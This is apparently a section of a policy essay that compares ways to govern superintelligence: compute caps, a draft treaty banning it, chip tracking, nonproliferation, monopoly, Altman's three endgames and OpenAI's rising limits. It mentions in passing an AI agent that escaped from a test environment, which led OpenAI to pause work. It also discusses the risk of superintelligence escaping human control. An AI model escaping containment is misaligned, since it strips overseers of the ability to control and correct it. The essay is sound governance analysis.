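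To enforce the line, Aguirre wants governments to track large-scale computing, cap the amount used to train and run AI, and license systems according to their risk. Developers of systems with all three traits would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even without negligence. He leaves open building more powerful systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to and knows how to do it safely.

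The most detailed proposal for a ban is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that enforces it worldwide. Its main rules are these:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
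- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on methods that lead toward superintelligence or that would make the treaty impossible to verify.
- Members respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and can go as far as disrupting a project.

People could keep using existing AI, and the treaty would encourage specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Members might lift the ban, perhaps decades later, once alignment researchers had a several-year record of success and there were strong controls on misuse.

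Scher and colleagues mainly fear that superintelligence will escape human control. If alignment works, much of their case for a halt no longer applies. They say governments would still want years to prepare for misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power. That is plausible, but it doesn't obviously justify a halt lasting decades.

Their reply to people who would rather build defenses is harder to dismiss. They think it is overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They don't show this, but a supporter of open weights has to bet that they are wrong.

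The two proposals date from 2025, and their limits would affect recent models differently. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a tenth of that, so the cap wouldn't have stopped them, though they might have needed a license under his scheme. The draft treaty's limit is a thousand times lower and would have ruled out even some of the open-weight models of 2025.

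### What happens as training gets cheaper?

A ban that intrudes on few people at first could eventually intrude on nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

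Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100 chips today. The table shows how many it would take later, at threefold and sixfold annual progress, if the training took just as long.

| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold progress | Chips needed, sixfold progress | How easy the threefold site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Difficult to conceal |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 | Satellites can usually spot it unless the owner hides it |
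| 4 | 1,200 | 77 | Its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 6 | 140 | 2 | It fits in one or two shipping containers |
| 8 | 15 | Less than 1 | It is below the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips |

The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, who studied how inspectors might find hidden data centers. A site with 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. People can make a site harder to find by deliberately hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and that about a million chips may have no traceable owner.

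New chips are much easier to track than old ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips. Governments could track every new chip from the factory or, if necessary, stop production. Finding hidden chips would then be a large job at the start, but not an endless one. If governments waited a few years, though, they would have many more chips to find, and each would be more dangerous.

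The other way to keep a ban from becoming more intrusive is to stop the research that makes training cheaper. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers, which would seriously restrict those people but affect almost no one else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests also banning research that would undermine verification, such as work on training one model across many scattered computers.

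AI complicates this, because a permitted model running on permitted chips could do the forbidden research without any human experts. Scher and colleagues recognize that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR guesses that AI already causes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which suggests that this point is near or past. A ban that began now would therefore have to be more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

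### Would the enforcers become the monopoly?

Naam's warning that remedies for misuse could lead to totalitarianism applies to these proposals. An agency that knows where every advanced chip is, questions researchers and can shut down data centers would be useful to a dictator.

*All Watched Over* (2026) supports the warning with two cases from American history in which the threat was real. There were Soviet spies when Senator Joseph McCarthy hunted communists in the 1950s, and the National Security Agency was tracking terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its mass surveillance. The essay argues that, in hindsight, neither threat justified the loss of liberty. It accepts safeguards but calls for testing whether the dangers exist and whether the safeguards work. This is good advice for risks people can survive and learn from.

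Countries other than the United States and China have an additional reason to worry. The draft treaty begins with an executive council of those two, which are also the countries best placed to build superintelligence if the treaty ends. If they kept it to themselves, they could keep everyone else from inventing things as fast, in every field and perhaps permanently, whereas the nuclear powers have kept most other countries from getting one kind of weapon. But this is an objection to letting two governments have superintelligence while others can't, and someone who fears that outcome could reasonably support a ban that binds those two governments as well, until the rest of the world has a say.

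Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse their system. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by defining the enforcers' powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the process transparent.

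The answer is effective against someone who would let the race continue, but less so against Naam, who also opposes control by ten people and thinks competition and open weights will prevent it. If a small lead can't grow into a monopoly, he has a good case that the enforcers are the greater danger, but if it can, competition alone won't prevent the outcome he most fears.

Wide distribution could also lead to heavy surveillance. If one group used a published model to kill a million people, the public would probably demand that the government find everyone else with a copy, which by then might mean searching homes. Tracking the chips that come out of two or three factories today threatens freedom much less, so people who care most about liberty have some reason to accept early, narrow controls.

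### Keeping it from terrorists

Nonproliferation would let people build superintelligence but keep it from those most likely to misuse it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues aim this policy at terrorists and small pariah states. They compare AI chips to uranium and recommend that governments track chips and stop smuggling, developers guard their models' weights against theft, and companies screen users and requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous genes.

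The plan's best feature is that rivals can agree on it. China and the United States may never trust each other with superintelligence, but neither wants a doomsday cult to have it. The plan also lets billions of people use a hosted system for medicine, law or business. It mostly rules out publishing the weights of the strongest models, since nobody can screen the users of a copy they don't control.

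But nonproliferation doesn't by itself prevent a monopoly, because the states that control the chips also control who may join them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a country that alone had superintelligence could build a totalitarian state nobody could overthrow, and they compare such a country to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. They count on the threat of sabotage to keep any one power from gaining such a monopoly.

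Falling costs are the other problem, as Toner argues. The table above applies to nonproliferation too, because a cult that needs 15 chips is much harder to stop than one that needs 100,000. So the plan may only delay the danger, unless the leading powers also restrict research or use the delay to build defenses.

### Would a few rulers let everyone live well?

If balances tend to collapse and bans are hard to enforce, we may end up with a monopoly. Some people think that most of humanity would be fine under one, because the rulers would give up almost nothing by being generous. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes this argument in detail.

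Giving eight billion people $50,000 a year each would cost $400 trillion, about four times the world's current output. If superintelligence made the economy a thousand times larger, the same payments would take only 0.4% of output. A misaligned AI might not care about people at all, but most humans care at least a little, and a ruler who kept 99% of output could still give everyone a comfortable life.

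The post argues that inequality isn't bad in itself, and that what matters is whether the people at the bottom have enough. Elon Musk could pay for millions of years of university, but that takes nothing away from the author's four years on a scholarship. It adds that if several people shared control, only a few of them would have to be generous for that to happen.

A commenter replies that people also want power over others, often more strongly than they want to help. This is a good answer, because a ruler who can feed the world with 0.4% of the economy can probably watch and humiliate everyone with a similar share. Abundance would therefore let a ruler act on a slight wish to dominate as easily as on a slight wish to be kind.

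Having several rulers doesn't solve this. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 30% chance of being generous and a 10% chance of wanting to dominate people. There is a 97% chance that at least one is generous and a 65% chance that at least one wants to dominate. A generous ruler can pay for everyone's food, but can protect people from a cruel ruler only if strong enough and willing to fight. The commenter adds that the rich tend to turn money into power by lobbying and buying media companies.

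The author would prefer to build welfare and political rights into the system from the start, so that people wouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. This would be much better than trusting the rulers, provided they couldn't change those guarantees later. But the people who control superintelligence while it is being built would have to agree to bind themselves, and everyone else would need a way to check that they had. Making the guarantees unchangeable would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

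So most people would plausibly be rich under a monopoly, and quite possibly happy. It's much less plausible that they would be secure, because their happiness would depend on a few people they couldn't remove.

### Altman's three endgames

Altman has long said that he wants power to be decentralized, but none of the three endgames he described to OpenAI staff in October 2026 would do without some central authority. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, gives a full account of The Information's report:

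- **An international regulator**, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman favors this one. He, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed something similar in 2023, with powers to inspect laboratories, require audits and track computing power and energy use.
- **A merger of the leading laboratories**, or at least of their work. Altman calls it the "Demis plan", after Hassabis, who suggested it about ten years ago. The model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share, and the merged laboratory would supply new models to the countries taking part.
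- **A single firm that shuts down the rest.** The first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its wealth to deprive the others of computing power. Altman calls this the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky, and says he included it only for completeness. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes his verdict: "Obviously I think that one's terrible."

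Of these options, only the regulator leaves room for many independent developers. The merged laboratory could share its models generously, but its customers would have no other supplier. Altman told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to support. He acknowledged that both the regulator and the merger require companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale.

Some coordination has begun. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would support independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, though the companies disagree about whether it should run its own tests. Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would let the US Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head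 of Nvidia, object that such rules would burden new developers and protect established ones. They have commercial reasons to say so, but a standards body founded by three of the leading laboratories could well make it harder for other developers to catch up.

### OpenAI's rising limits

The limits Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30, which would require safeguards before each increase, are a compromise between a ban and free development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they want the limits to depend on how AI compares with people, so the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

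OpenAI still supports wide distribution, and its *Built for broad benefit* calls a future with broadly distributed power the safer one. But the company no longer thinks distribution is enough. According to its *Introducing AI Futures*, power is badly balanced if a few actors dominate everyone else or if any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of people.

The November proposal is relevant to a world where alignment works. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". An owner who can't follow what a system is doing can't tell whether it has understood their wishes, and giving everyone such a system would leave everyone with the same problem.

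OpenAI suggests measuring AI by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But a model that learns by trial and error can become much better at hacking or research without predicting text any better, and Kaplan objects that laboratories could easily game the measure.

The proposal also doesn't set an initial limit, name anyone to check that laboratories comply, or specify a penalty for those that don't. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI itself uses this disadvantage to argue for shared rules.

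Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps could help if rivals copied them, but any rival that didn't would gain on Anthropic. A lasting limit would therefore need an enforcer much like the one a ban needs.

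### The options compared

| Option | Main way it fails | Can people reverse the failure? | What must somebody enforce? | What do we lose if its premises are wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights for everyone | Someone uses a copy for an attack that nobody can stop | No, because nobody can recall the copies | Every government controls dangerous materials and punishes misuse | Possibly most human lives, if attack beats defense |
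| Enforced balance among many holders | One holder secretly pulls ahead, or rivals fight | Only while the others can still resist together | Rival states inspect one another's research, hardware and sharing | The balance itself, to a war or a monopoly |
| Nonproliferation | The capability leaks, or the few holders abuse everyone else | A leak, no; abuse, perhaps, if the holders still check one another | Leading states track chips, and companies guard weights and screen users | The independence of excluded countries, with no lasting safety in return |
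| Monopoly | The rulers are cruel, or their successors are | Probably only if the rulers allow it | The monopolist stops all rivals, permanently | Everyone else's freedom, perhaps forever |
| Rising limits | Laboratories game the measure or raise the limit too soon | Sometimes, if hosts can still withdraw the models | A body that nobody has yet named tests models before each step | Some benefits if limits are too low, and control if they are too high |
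| Prohibition | Someone builds superintelligence in secret, or the ban outlives its reasons | An unnecessary ban, yes; a secret success, probably not | A coalition led by the United States and China limits chips, training and research | Years or decades of cures and growth |

### Which mistakes could people undo?

If we don't know whether wide distribution is safe, we have a strong reason to wait, because a developer can't recall published weights. If it learns after publishing that defenses don't work, copies will already be on thousands of computers, and some owners won't delete them. A government that has banned superintelligence can allow publication the day after it learns that defenses work.

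Even a temporary ban does permanent harm, though, if people die during it of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. The ban might also last too long. If lifting it requires expert consensus on safety, for example, a small group of skeptics, or officials who want to keep their jobs, could put off the decision indefinitely.

An even better answer for Naam's side is that a monopoly may be as permanent as a published model. Naam's interviewers call a singleton "an uncorrectable monopoly". We can reverse a ban only while its enforcers are willing to give up their power or the rest of us can make them. If there were a 1% chance each year that they turned the ban into their own monopoly, the chance over thirty years would be 26%.

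Monopolies on powerful technology haven't always lasted. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both countries built nuclear weapons. A monopolist with superintelligence might not need to use military force, since it could find each rival project early and disable it through a computer network. The nuclear case is therefore only weak evidence that such a monopoly would end.

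Open weights and monopoly could both be permanent, so we can't choose between them on irreversibility alone. But irreversibility is a reason to prefer arrangements that leave more choices open, such as hosted access to systems below a limit. A host can withdraw a model that proves dangerous, and a government can later allow its publication if it proves safe. This works only if there are several hosts and nobody controls them all.

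A ban won't remain feasible indefinitely either. It gets harder to enforce each year as training takes fewer chips and more chips are made, even if nobody publishes another model. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 16 in about five years. Governments that want to be able to impose a ban later would have to start counting chips well before they decide whether to do so.
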